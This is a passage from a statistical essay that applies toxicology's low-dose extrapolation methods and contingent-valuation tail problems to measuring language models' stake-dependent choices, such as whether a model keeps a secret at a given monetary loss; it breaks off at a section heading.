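Their solution was a probit line on a log axis with a deliberately shallow slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose. Ordinary poisons have slopes of 10 to 50 or more on this scale, and antibiotics have slopes of about 3. With no tumors in 100 mice, the calculation starts from the upper limit on the risk, 4.5%, which has a probit score of −1.695. A risk of 1 in 100 million has a score of −5.612, which is 3.917 lower, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300. The divisor is 190,000 with only 10 tumor-free mice and 1,000 with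 1,000 mice, so a larger tumor-free experiment allows a higher safe dose. For methylcholanthrene, a potent carcinogen, the rule gave a safe dose about 2,700 times smaller than the lowest dose in the experiment, which had caused no tumors in 79 mice.

The rule is cautious only if the average slope over the untested region is at least one. In the confidence dilemma, starting from 80% at $1,000, it puts the 99% point at about $30,500, which is four times the fitted probit estimate but still below the log-log estimate of $37,100. The probit tail also shrinks quickly at very low doses. Going from the same 4.5% to 1 in 100 million means dividing the dose by 8,300 on the probit curve, compared with 4.5 million on a straight line down to zero.

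*An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* dealt better with tumors that occur without the chemical and with several doses at once, but kept the slope of one. US agencies came to prefer straight-line extrapolation, usually to a "virtually safe dose" with a lifetime risk of one in a million. They preferred it mainly out of caution, but even a straight line can underestimate the risk if the tested dose already lies on a plateau.

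### Curves that fit alike and disagree about low doses

Several of the curves toxicologists compared are already familiar under other names. The log-normal model is a probit link on a log axis. The Weibull model,

P = 1 − exp(−qdᵏ)

where d is the dose, is a complementary log-log link on a log axis, because qdᵏ equals exp(ln q + k ln d). The one-hit model, which assumes that a single molecular event can start a cancer, is the special case k = 1. At low doses its risk is proportional to the dose.

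In *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, Crump (1984) fitted four models to data on rib anomalies in rat fetuses exposed to hexachlorobenzene. The anomaly rate rose from zero in the unexposed group to 26% at 60 mg/kg. All four models fitted well, with goodness-of-fit p-values between 0.76 and 0.95. The table shows the dose in mg/kg at which each model predicts a given extra risk, meaning the risk among animals that would otherwise have been unaffected.

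| Extra risk | One-hit | Polynomial | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| 5% | 10.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00021 | 0.00022 | 0.00026 | 0.050 |

Crump's versions of the one-hit and polynomial models also allow for a threshold dose. At 10%, the models' estimated doses agree to within about 6%, but at one in a million the highest is almost 240 times the lowest. Confidence limits do not cover this disagreement, since the log-normal model's 95% lower limit of 0.0048 mg/kg is 18 times the highest best estimate from the other three. The agreement among those three is not evidence that they are right, because they all reduce to nearly the same straight line at low doses in this dataset. Similarly, four models fitted to Crump's data on intestinal anomalies from the dioxin TCDD, with p-values of 0.85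 to 0.92, agreed closely at 10% but differed about 100-fold at one in a million.

A very large experiment did not settle the question either. In the "ED01" study, a US government laboratory exposed about 24,000 mice to the carcinogen 2-AAF to measure responses down to 1%. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 report *Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment*, one analyst put the dose with a one-in-a-million risk of liver cancer at 0.000045 parts per million under the one-hit model and 0.0045 under the Weibull model. The first figure looks too low, because it implies tumors in about nine mice out of ten at 100 parts per million, while the graph of that fit has a scale that stops at 50%. If the one-hit curve stayed below 50%, the two doses would differ by a factor of roughly twenty or less. The Weibull model fitted better, but another analyst, Gaylor,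 argued that several models fitted about equally well and predicted very different risks below the lowest tested dose. For saccharin, *Scientific Limitations to Extrapolating Data on Cancer Risk from Animals to Humans* reports that predictions of low-dose tumor rates ranged over six orders of magnitude.

The confidence dilemma behaves in the same way. On a log axis, the fitted curves predict that the model would betray the user once in a million answers at a loss of about $8 with the log-log link, 47 cents with the probit, a third of a cent with the logistic, and six thousandths of a cent with the complementary log-log. The curves fitted on a linear axis never get that low, since they all predict a rate of at least 13% at a loss of $0.

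The central limit theorem can support using a probit link on a log axis, but it does not make the fitted curve reliable far into the tails. If many small influences multiply together to determine each individual's tolerance, the theorem implies that tolerances are roughly log-normal, which would justify that link and axis. A similar argument supported the probit link for averages over many wordings. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) tests the tail by multiplying ten skewed variables together and comparing the result with its log-normal approximation. The two matched closely between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but where the true risk was 1 in 100,000, the approximation gave 1 in 100 million. The theorem describes the limit as the number of influences grows, and with a finite number the relative error is largest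 in the tails.

Crump and colleagues also fitted three distributions to 198 datasets on how people's bodies process chemicals. The log-normal fitted best in only 38 of them, usually by a small margin, and one of the other two fitted best in the rest. In a worked example, the dose with a risk of 1 in 100,000 on a log-normal curve had a risk of 1 in 100 on a gamma curve of similar shape. They point out that a curve could match the log-normal exactly at every risk above 1% and then drop to zero at half the dose that gives a 1% risk, so no experiment confined to risks above 1% could distinguish the two.

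Weil (1972) rejected extrapolating from fitted curves. He used an example to show that extrapolating even to a 35% response, not far from the 50% point, could be highly inaccurate, because slopes vary with the strain, sex, age and diet of the animals. For cancer he recommended a fixed safety factor, such as 1/5,000 of the lowest dose with an effect. This avoids choosing a curve but gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

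### Staying near the data

Crump proposed a compromise called the benchmark dose, which is the lower confidence limit on the dose that causes a small but measurable increase in risk, usually between 1% and 10%. A regulator divides it by a safety factor to set a permitted intake. For hexachlorobenzene at 10% extra risk, the benchmark dose is 17.4 mg/kg under the one-hit, polynomial and Weibull models, and 14.2 mg/kg under the log-normal model.

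This works because the quantity is easier to estimate. In the confidence dilemma, the equivalent would be to report a 90% point, which lies only a little beyond the highest tested rate. The eight curves' 90% points range from about $1,160 to $2,400, a twofold range, while their 99% points cover a 25-fold range.

The benchmark dose, the dose estimated to produce a chosen response, is less robust when it lies well below the lowest tested dose. Crump fitted four models to measurements of liver fat in rats exposed to carbon tetrachloride, where the lowest dose above zero was 150 parts per million. Each model gave a lower limit on the benchmark dose. For a 10% increase in liver fat, the highest of these limits was about twice the lowest. For a 1% increase, it was nine times the lowest, even though all four models fitted adequately.

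The method also leaves the original question unanswered, because dividing by a safety factor does not give the risk at the resulting dose. Crump conceded that the factors are largely arbitrary, and suspected that the traditional factor of 100 came partly from people having ten fingers. Reporting a 90% point similarly gives no estimate of how often the model keeps the secret at $10,000.

### Averaging over curves

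Another response is to fit several curves and average them. The paper on *bmd*, a software package for benchmark doses, explains the motivation. An analyst who picks the best-fitting curve and then ignores the others leaves out the uncertainty in that choice, so the lower limit on the dose can come out too high to protect people. A common method gives curve i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−AICᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−AICⱼ/2)

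where AIC is Akaike's information criterion, on which lower values are better.

Averaging works well when the data can discriminate between the candidates. The European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the risk assessment on 3‐monochloropropane diol and its fatty acid esters* (2018), on a group of food contaminants, fitted logistic curves on both a linear and a log dose axis. The estimated dose with a 10% extra risk was 8.49 on the linear axis and 1.23 on the log axis. The linear version's AIC was 13 points worse, so its weight in the average was 0.00, compared with 0.21 for the log version. The probit link showed the same pattern, with doses of 7.94 and 1.55 respectively.

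When the data can't distinguish between the curves, their average prediction depends on which curves the analyst included. All eight curves in the confidence dilemma fit perfectly with two parameters each, so they receive equal weights. On average, they predict a 0.6% chance that the model keeps the secret at $10,000. The four log-axis curves alone average 1.3%. Adding the heavy-tailed cauchit link on a log axis, which also fits perfectly and predicts 7.6%, raises that average to 2.5%. Near-duplicate curves also distort the average because they count one shape several times. With equal weights, the geometric mean of Crump's four one-in-a-million doses for hexachlorobenzene is 0.0009 mg/kg. Dropping the one-hit and polynomial models, which nearly duplicate the Weibull, quadruples that mean.

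The *bmd* paper acknowledges that the flexibility of the candidate curves partly substitutes for missing data. Official lists of candidates make results easier to compare, but the results still depend on that flexibility. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* follows the European authority's guidance and averages 16 models, but these are eight curve shapes, each with two assumptions about noise. Results also depend on the limits placed on the parameters. *Dichotomous Endpoints*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the agency's software restricts the Weibull and log-logistic models by default, but not the log-probit. Crump required the Weibull power k to be at least 1, which would have excluded the complementary log-log curve for the confidence dilemma because its power is 0.86. According to *The Long Goodbye*, a 2022 paper on chemical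 mixtures, experts now favor leaving the power free and partly replacing the restrictions with Bayesian priors that discourage implausible values.

### Testing the extreme stake directly

Toxicologists extrapolate because they can't afford the alternative. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* describes "mega-mouse" experiments at very low doses as futile. But asking a language model about a loss of $10,000 costs no more than asking about $100. If a researcher collects 1,000 answers at $10,000, the log-axis curves predict that the model will keep the secret about 30 times (log-log), 15 times (logistic), 6 times (probit) or not at all (complementary log-log). If the model reveals the secret every time, Mantel and Bryan's formula puts the true rate of keeping it below 0.46% with 99% assurance, which is low enough to rule out the first three curves.

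Rates near one in a million are still hard to measure by sampling, since showing that a rate is below that level takes about 4.6 million unanimous answers. If the model answers with a single letter and the researcher can read its final scores (logits), one reading of those scores is enough. At temperature 1, a logit margin of 13.8 in favor of revealing the secret means the model has about a one in a million chance of keeping it. This method does not work for models that reason first, because the rare answer then usually comes from a rare line of reasoning.

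Rare wordings cause a similar problem. Suppose the model keeps the secret under one wording in a hundred, however large the loss. Its overall rate of keeping the secret then cannot fall below 1%. This floor is also a plateau, so extrapolating with any of the standard curves will fail. A researcher who tries five wordings has a 95% chance of missing the exception. For measuring the tail, a few answers to each of many wordings are therefore better than many answers to each of a few.

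Very rare answers need checking before anyone counts them as choices. Mantel and Bryan noted that in a huge group of animals, a few unusual illnesses will almost certainly appear by chance, and investigators will have to admit the drug may have caused them. Similarly, if a model keeps the secret in one of 10,000 answers at $10,000, it may have misread the prompt that time. Where the model gives reasons, reading those few answers takes little time and may reveal the cause.

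The main obstacle to testing extreme stakes directly is that they can change how the model interprets the prompt. A friend who keeps quiet about a faulty used car might cost someone $5,000, but not $50 million. At $50 million, the model may treat the scenario as a joke, a trick or a test of its behavior. For example, the models Cedro and colleagues tested often described free money as suspicious. Toxicologists have a similar problem at high doses, and *The Long Goodbye* describes dropping the highest doses from a fit when the response has already leveled off. A researcher who dropped extreme stakes for the same reason would need evidence that the scenario was no longer believable at those stakes. Otherwise, the dropped answers might be the ones that contradict the curve.

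It helps to choose a scenario that stays believable over the whole range of stakes, such as a house sale instead of a used car sale. The researcher can also test the same large loss in two scenarios, one where it is ordinary and one where it is absurd. If the model keeps the secret at similar rates in both scenarios when the loss is small, but much more often in the second when the loss is large, the absurdity is probably affecting its answers.

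Testing directly at high stakes removes the need to extrapolate along the stakes scale, but researchers must still extrapolate from test prompts to real use. Toxicologists also extrapolate a second time, from mice to people, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the choice of scaling rule alone could change the estimated human risk by a factor of up to 40. The change of setting may matter even more for language models, as it did when Jaipersaud and Creager put a bare choice inside a short story. A rate measured at $10,000 with a bare prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for the same loss in a real conversation, however many answers the researcher collects.

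## Why can the average acceptable stake be far above the 50% point?

The untested end of a trade-off curve also affects the average acceptable stake. On the log-axis logistic curve for the confidence dilemma, the 50% point is $316, but the average loss the model accepts before it reveals the secret is about $1,625. If the two observed rates were 25% and 75% instead of 20% and 80%, the 50% point would still be $316, but the average would be infinite. Economists encountered this problem decades ago in surveys that ask people what they would pay to clean up a river or protect a rare bird, and it has already distorted some published averages for language models.

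### A curve as a distribution of thresholds

Suppose that, for each wording of the confidence dilemma, the model keeps the secret when the loss is below some threshold and reveals it when the loss is above. The height of the curve at any loss is then the share of wordings whose threshold is at or below that loss. This is the toxicologists' tolerance model. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, draw the same analogy for surveys, where the stated price is the dose, the yes or no is the response, and the most a person would pay is the tolerance.

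On this reading, the 50% point is the median threshold. The mean threshold is the area between the curve and 100%:

mean = ∫₀^∞ (1 − P(x)) dx

Here 1 − P(x) is the share of wordings under which the model still keeps the secret at a loss of x. A wording with a threshold of $500 counts toward that share only for the first 500 dollars of loss, so adding up the shares dollar by dollar gives the average threshold.

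For the logistic curve on a linear axis, the integral is ln(1 + e^(−a))/b = 1.863/0.00308, or $605. This curve implies that 16% of thresholds are negative, and the formula counts them as $0. Leaving them negative would give an average of $550, the same as the median, and dropping them would give $716.

For the probit curve on a log axis, the natural logarithms of the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 1.368. The mean is the 50% point times e^(σ²/2), or $316 × 2.55 = $806. For the logistic curve on a log axis, with slope s in natural-log units, the mean is

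x₅₀ · (π/s) / sin(π/s)

With s = 1.204, this is $316 × 5.14, or about $1,625.

| Curve | 50% point | Mean, rates of 20% and 80% | Mean, rates of 25% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, linear axis | $550 | $605 | $645 |
| Probit, log axis | $316 | $806 | $1,357 |
| Logistic, log axis | $316 | $1,625 | infinite |

With the original rates, the two log-axis curves nearly coincide between $100 and $1,000, yet one mean is twice the other. The difference comes from untested losses. On the logistic curve, losses above $1,000 contribute $1,186 of the $1,625 mean. At a loss of $1,625, the model on that curve reveals the secret in 88% of its answers, so the mean is not a point of indifference.

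### When the mean is infinite

With rates of 20% and 80%, the odds of revealing the secret grow 16-fold with each tenfold increase in the loss. At large losses, the share of wordings that still keep the secret therefore falls to about a sixteenth with each tenfold step, while each step covers a dollar range ten times as wide as the previous step. Each step adds about 10/16 as much to the mean as the previous one, so the total converges to a finite value.

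With rates of 25% and 75%, the odds grow only ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1, over a tenfold range of stakes. Each tenfold step then adds about 10/9 as much to the mean as the one before, so the total grows without limit. In natural-log units the slope is 2 ln 3/ln 10, or 0.954, and a logistic curve on a log axis has a finite mean only when that slope is above 1. In the confidence dilemma, the slope reaches 1 at rates of about 24% and 76%.

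Sampling noise can therefore determine whether the mean is finite. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, with 100 answers collected at each loss, about 7% of repeated experiments will produce an infinite mean. An approximate 95% interval for the 50% point runs from $237 to $422, while the one for the mean has no upper limit.

A plateau also puts the average far above the 50% point, whichever link is used. If the model keeps the secret for 1% of wordings no matter how large the loss, those wordings have no finite threshold, so the average over all wordings is infinite.

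### What valuation surveys found

In a contingent valuation survey, each person says whether they would pay one stated price, often as a tax, for something that has no market price. A yes corresponds to keeping the secret, since both become rarer as the amount rises. Economists usually want the mean amount people would pay, because multiplying it by the number of households gives a total benefit to compare with a project's cost.

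In *Use of dichotomous choice nonmarket methods to value the whooping crane resource*, Bowker and Stoll (1985) found that models with similar fits could give very different values for preserving the birds, whether they used the mean or the median. A few years later, Boyle reported in *Dichotomous-Choice, Contingent-Valuation Questions* that Bowker and Stoll's models had predicted between 74% and 78% of answers correctly, and that the two models derived from economic theory gave values 25% apart on average.

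Boyle's own 1990 example was more extreme. It came from a survey of people in Illinois about paying to protect a nature preserve from flooding by Lake Michigan. One logistic model used the payment in dollars, and the other used the logarithm of the share of income left after paying (which is not quite the log axis used here). Among 93 people from the two nearest counties, the models predicted 71% and 75% of answers correctly and had the same R², but the mean values were $41 and $111. Among 173 people from the rest of the state, they were $37 and $96. Boyle warned against choosing a model by fit alone, because the prices in a survey seldom cover the whole curve and the long tails can strongly affect the mean.

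Kerr (2000), in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, analyzed 824 answers to 25 different prices between $2 and $297 from a New Zealand survey about cleaning up the Waimakariri River. A logistic curve on a log axis made the observed answers roughly 50,000 times as probable as a logistic curve on a linear axis, with the same number of parameters. The log-axis curve had a median of $44 and an infinite mean, while the linear-axis curve had a median of $64 and a mean of $111.

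Kerr then tried other shapes. Several of them fitted as well as the log-axis logistic curve while giving finite means, including these four:

| Curve | Median | Mean | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-axis logistic, forced to reach zero at a finite price | $46 | $134 | $100 to $9,431 |
| Weibull | $48 | $171 | $128 to $292 |
| Weibull, multiplied by a constant | $45 | $215 | $169 to $1,318 |
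| Log-axis logistic, shifted down by a constant | $44 | $308 | $121 to infinity |

The medians are within $4 of each other, but the highest mean is more than twice the lowest. Kerr concluded that no amount of curve fitting will solve the problem, because the analyst could already have the correct curve among the candidates and be unable to recognize it.

Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, tried testing higher prices as a solution. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a program to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird. Each person saw one of twelve one-time taxes, from $25 to $10,000. At $10,000, 23% still voted yes. Parsons and Myers then calculated a deliberately low estimate of the mean repeatedly, each time as if the survey had stopped at a different top price.

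| Highest price included | Share voting yes at that price | Low estimate of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 41% | $102 |
| $500 | 35% | $204 |
| $1,000 | 25% | $327 |
| $3,000 | 38% | $897 |
| $10,000 | 23% | $2,254 |

The median was $89 throughout. With all the prices included, the $10,000 group alone accounted for 84% of the mean.

Parsons and Myers did not believe the resulting value, which implied between $400,000 and $900,000 per bird in a sample where only 12% of people had heard of the species. They suspected that many respondents were expressing support without treating the tax as real. Giving less weight to uncertain voters reduced the mean to $1,030, and replacing the stated tax with the amount each person expected to pay reduced it to $1,508, but both are still very high. The problem is also common, since in about 60% of the 86 earlier studies they reviewed, at least 20% of people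 said yes to the highest price in at least one version of the survey.

The same doubt applies to a language model's answers at extreme stakes. Raising the top stake will show whether the tail exists, but not whether the answers in it are real trade-offs.

### Medians, cut-offs and lower bounds

Reporting the median avoids most of this, provided the tested stakes fall on both sides of 50%. The median still depends somewhat on the curve, as Bowker and Stoll found and as the $316 and $550 in the confidence dilemma show. It also ignores how far the other thresholds are from the middle. If three wordings have thresholds of $100, $316 and $10,000, the median is $316, and it would still be $316 if the last threshold were $400.

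Souter and Bowker (1998) describe the case for using a mean with an upper cut-off instead: it is consistent with theoretical constraints, statistically efficient, and possible to aggregate. For a language model, only aggregation is a clear advantage over the median, and only for someone who needs a total. Even then, the mean threshold may be the wrong quantity. To estimate how much third parties would lose through a model's silence, an organization should multiply each loss that realistically occurs by the chance that the model keeps the secret at that loss. This calculation requires no thresholds, and no stakes beyond those that arise in practice.

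A cut-off makes every mean finite by stopping the integral at some maximum stake, which treats every threshold above the maximum as equal to it. Here is the effect on the log-axis logistic curve:

| Cut-off | Mean, rates of 20% and 80% | Mean, rates of 25% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $439 | $454 |
| $10,000 | $861 | $1,172 |
| $100,000 | $1,147 | $2,058 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,326 | $3,056 |
| None | $1,625 | infinite |

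A cut-off at the highest tested stake removes most of the dependence on the link. With rates of 20% and 80%, the probit curve gives $441 at a cut-off of $1,000, almost the same as the logistic. (Dropping the thresholds above $1,000 altogether, which some analysts also call truncation, would give $299 for the logistic curve.) But the mean still depends on the cut-off, which the researcher chose. Parsons and Myers object that cutting off the tail hides the problem and makes an unstable estimate look cautious.

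The Turnbull lower bound goes further and does without a fitted curve. It moves every threshold down to the nearest tested stake below it. Faccioli and Moeltner (2024), in *Random Forests for Contingent Valuation*, give a formula that we can write as

lower bound = Σⱼ xⱼ (Pⱼ₊₁ − Pⱼ)

where the xⱼ are the tested stakes in rising order, starting from an added stake of $0 with a rate of 0%, and the last rate in the sum is 100%. In the confidence dilemma, 20% of thresholds count as $0, 60% as $100 and 20% as $1,000:

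0.2 × $0 + 0.6 × $100 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $260

This assumes that no threshold is negative and that the true rate never falls as the stakes rise, so the analyst pools neighboring stakes wherever the observed rate falls. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve between or beyond the tested stakes. Moving every threshold up instead of down gives no finite upper bound, so the two rates give only a lower bound of $260 on the mean, not an estimate of it.

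The bound also rises when the researcher tests a higher stake. If the model keeps the secret in 1.5% of answers at $10,000, as the log-axis logistic curve predicts, the bound becomes $398. Parsons and Myers calculated the low estimates for the red knot in essentially this way, and those estimates rose 22-fold for the same reason.

Economists have tried to estimate the missing tail with Bengt Kriström's method, which extends a straight line from the last two prices to the price at which nobody would say yes. *Fat Tails, Flat Tails, and Willingness to Pay* (Lewis, Richardson and Whitehead, 2024) compares this method with the Turnbull bound in 120 data sets. In a survey from Kuwait, 39% of people said yes at the second-highest price and 38% at the highest. The Turnbull bound was 1,389, and Kriström's method gave 50,828. In another survey, 6% said yes at both $350 and $500. One fewer yes at $500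 would have raised the estimated price at which nobody would pay from $612 to $3,650. Lewis and colleagues prefer to calculate the slope from all the prices, which reduces the Kuwaiti estimate to 2,011, though they accept that critics will call this ad hoc.

*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) applied six methods to the same 120 data sets. The average Turnbull bound was 332, and the average mean from a linear-axis logistic curve, with negative values cut off, was 1,100. These averages combine different currencies without conversion, so a few data sets with large numbers dominate them. When the 21 data sets with a negative ordinary logistic estimate were left out, the average logistic mean fell from 1,100 to 617, while the average Turnbull bound hardly changed.

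All six methods gave estimates between $18 and $21 for one set of textbook data, in which the share of people saying yes fell from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50. A graded dilemma that covers almost the whole rise from 0 to 100%, with several stakes in between, should give similarly stable results.

### The average prices of inconvenience

Cedro and colleagues summarized each model with the average of its four prices. Two of Mixtral 8x22B's prices lay outside the tested range, below €0.10 for hunger and above €1,000 for the shock. Their published average of €252.72 matches what we get by entering these results as €0.10 and €1,000:

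(7.95 + 2.84 + 0.10 + 1,000) / 4 = 252.72

Mixtral's refusal contributes €250 to its average. If the rewards had gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, its average would have been €2,502.72. If the rewards had stopped at €100, its average would have been €27.72, and GPT-4o would have had the highest average, at €37.69.

A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the prices, is less sensitive to the limit.

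| Model | Average price | Geometric mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €1.70 | €1.20 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €1.96 | €1.63 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €3.28 | €2.76 | 3.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €19.23 | €12.42 | 5.25 |
| GPT-4o | €49.87 | €25.28 | 5.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €252.72 | €6.89 | 3.75 |

Mixtral has by far the highest average price but only the third-highest geometric mean. Raising the upper limit to €10,000 would increase that geometric mean to €12.26. Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean is as sensitive to the lower limit as to the upper one, and entering the hunger price as €0.01 would reduce it to €3.88.

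Cedro and colleagues also report the average rank, which puts Mixtral fourth of six. This rank does not depend on either limit as long as Mixtral's price stays the lowest for hunger and the highest for the shock. But ranks leave out the size of the differences, and the average hides that Mixtral came first in one scenario and last in another.

The refusal also changes how the discomforts compare. The average price over the six models is €192.96 for the shock, about 13 times the €14.67 for an hour's hunger. The median price is higher for hunger, at about €5.10 compared with €3.30 for the shock. Four of the six models accepted the shock for less than €5.

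Cedro and colleagues varied the prompt for the 60-minute wait and got a small distribution of thresholds like those described above. Llama's price was between €0.92 and €6.14 in ten of the eleven versions, but in the Chinese version it refused every reward up to €1,000. The average is €92.31, and the median is €0.96. Neither figure alone describes the model well, so it would be clearer to report the median together with the Chinese result.

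## How can one tell whether a curve fits well enough?

Checking a trade-off curve takes at least three stakes, because every candidate curve can fit two exactly. The choice of the extra stakes matters more than the choice of test. In the confidence dilemma, about 120 answers at each of three well-chosen losses will usually show which stakes scale is wrong, but telling a logistic curve from a probit curve takes thousands. These figures assume independent answers, which language models often don't give.

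### Choosing stakes that separate the candidates

A third loss of $316 is a good test of the axis, since the logistic curve predicts a rate of 33% there on a linear axis and 50% on a log axis. Suppose the linear curve is correct and the researcher tests the log curve at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of rejecting it, the researcher needs

n = ( (1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) )²

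answers at $316, where p₀ is the rate the tested curve predicts and p₁ is the true rate. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.327, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.394 and the gap is 0.173, so n is about 63. (*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a similar calculation for two observed rates.)

That figure is too low because it assumes the prediction of 50% is exact. The prediction depends on the observed rates at $100 and $1,000, which have sampling errors. Allowing for these errors raises the requirement to about 116 answers at each of the three losses. With 100 answers at each, the chance of detecting that the axis is wrong is about 74%.

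The same third loss cannot distinguish the logistic link from the probit, since both predict 50% at $316. Below the tested range, the best loss to test is near $24, where the logistic predicts 4.3% and the probit 3.0%. The formula then gives ((0.397 + 0.143)/0.0132)², or about 1,700 answers. Allowing for errors in the other two rates raises this to about 2,900 at each loss.

Statisticians have long known that these two curves are hard to tell apart. In 1967 Chambers and Cox calculated the power of a test between them for experiments with three doses. Even with the doses spaced to suit the test, about 1,000 observations gave only modest sensitivity. The two links also agree closely on the 50% point, so a researcher who wants an exchange rate should use the language model's answers to choose the stakes scale rather than the link.

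### Five losses and five curves

Suppose the researcher now collects 100 independent answers at each of five losses, and the two original rates stay the same.

| Loss | $32 | $100 | $316 | $1,000 | $3,162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret revealed | 4% | 20% | 47% | 80% | 97% |
| Log odds | −3.18 | −1.39 | −0.12 | 1.39 | 3.48 |

The quickest check is to plot the log odds against the loss and again against its logarithm. If the link is logistic, the points should lie on a straight line on the correct axis. On the log axis, the log odds rise by 1.79, 1.27, 1.51 and 2.09 over the four equal steps, so the points lie on a fairly straight line. On the linear axis, they rise by 2.6 per extra $100 between the two lowest losses and by only 0.1 between the two highest, so the points bend sharply.

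People reading the plot tend to give every point the same weight, but the standard error of the log odds is 0.2 at a rate of 47% and 0.6 at a rate of 97%. A bend that depends only on the end points may therefore be noise. A rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds and cannot be plotted unless the researcher adds 0.5 to the count of each answer. For a link other than the logit, the vertical axis should show that link's score.

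A more formal check compares the curve with a model that has a free probability at each stake, much as Kireyev did with a separate effect for each tenth of the price range. The deviance measures how much worse the curve does:

D = 2 Σ n · [ y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)) ]

where n is the number of answers at a stake, y the observed rate and p the fitted one. If the curve is correct and the answers are independent, D roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of stakes minus the number of parameters, here 5 − 2 = 3, so values above 7.8 are significant at the 5% level.

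| Curve | Deviance | p-value | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, log axis | 0.7 | 0.87 | $322 |
| Logistic, log axis | 1.6 | 0.67 | $324 |
| Complementary log-log, log axis | 3.8 | 0.28 | $398 |
| Log-log, log axis | 9.8 | 0.02 | $261 |
| Logistic, linear axis | 44.0 | below 0.000001 | $588 |

The linear axis fails badly with the logistic link, and the log-log link fails narrowly. Three curves pass, and their 50% points differ by almost a quarter. A pass means only that the test detected no problem with 500 answers.

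Deviance is unreliable when there are few answers at each stake. Cedro and colleagues asked five times at each of 100 rewards, and the chi-squared approximation fails with groups that small. Wichmann and Hill, who explain how to fit and check the similar curves psychologists use in *The psychometric function I* (2000), showed that large-sample methods can mislead in experiments of typical size. The alternative is to simulate many data sets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and see how often the simulated deviance exceeds the real one. Merging neighboring stakes into larger groups also helps.

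*Self–other discrimination in face recognition depending on personal familiarity* instead uses a rule of thumb, accepting fits whose deviance divided by the number of stimulus levels is below about 2. The log-log curve has a ratio of 1.95, so it passes by this rule even though the chi-squared test rejects it.

### Curvature and link tests

The deviance test covers every kind of misfit at once, so it is weak against any particular kind. Adding a curvature term, such as c·(log x)², and testing whether c differs from zero checks for a single bend. For the complementary log-log curve, the bend accounts for about 3.4 of the 3.8 units of deviance. With one degree of freedom instead of three, the p-value drops from 0.28 to about 0.07, so the curve looks much more doubtful than the overall test suggested. *Designs for discrimination between binary response models* (1988) proves a related result,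 that under certain conditions a test between two such models can reach its maximum power when it has one degree of freedom.

Curvature tests miss departures that are the same at both ends of the curve. When a probit curve is correct, a logistic fit is too shallow in both tails, so there is no overall bend for the test to detect. In the example, adding curvature to the log-axis logistic curve lowers its deviance by less than 0.5.

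*Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models* (Pregibon, 1980) proposes testing a link by embedding it in a larger family of links and approximating the difference with an extra term. In Stata's *linktest* version, the analyst fits the curve, takes its score s at each stake, and refits the model with s and s² as the only explanatory variables. If the coefficient on s² differs from zero, the model is misspecified.

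For a graded dilemma with one stake variable, this turns out to be the curvature test again. Since s = a + b·g(x),

s² = a² + 2ab·g(x) + b²·g(x)²

and a model with s and s² can produce exactly the same curves as one with g(x) and g(x)². Running both and reporting that the curve passed two tests would count one result twice. The link test becomes a separate check only when the model has other variables, such as a separate offset for each wording.

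Neither version shows whether the misfit comes from the link or the axis, since a skewed link, a shifted scale and a plateau can all produce the same bend.

### Information criteria and held-out stakes

Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds 2 to the deviance for each parameter, up to a constant that is the same for every model. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, which is 6.2 for 500 answers. All five curves have two parameters, so both criteria rank them as deviance does. The criteria are more useful for deciding whether a plateau or an adjustable link justifies its extra parameter. Because they only rank the candidates, the top-ranked curve may still fit badly. A small lead is also weak evidence that one curve is better than another. The probit curve leads the logistic by 0.9, so the data are about 1.5 times as probable under the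 probit.

A large BIC lead for one model over another can also be unreliable if the answers come in groups. Marks and Vollberg compared two models of Kimi K2.5's choices in their stock-trading task, one using Kimi's own ratings of how outcomes would feel and the other using only money. The ratings model led by 182 BIC points, and analysts usually treat a lead of 10 as decisive. But the 95% interval for the lead ran from −63 to 391, so it was uncertain which model fit better.

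If the curve will be used at high stakes, the researcher should fit it without the highest stake and then try to predict the result there. Here are the predictions for a loss of $3,162, from fits to the four smaller losses:

| Curve | Secret kept, predicted | Secret kept, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log axis | 5.6% | 3% |
| Complementary log-log, log axis | 0.7% | 3% |
| Logistic, linear axis | 0.01% | 3% |

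The log-axis logistic prediction is well within sampling error. If the complementary log-log prediction were exact, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing three or more kept secrets in 100 answers. For the linear curve, the chance is less than one in a million.

This check covers only one step beyond the fitted range. A plateau that begins above $3,162 would leave no trace in it.

### When answers come in groups

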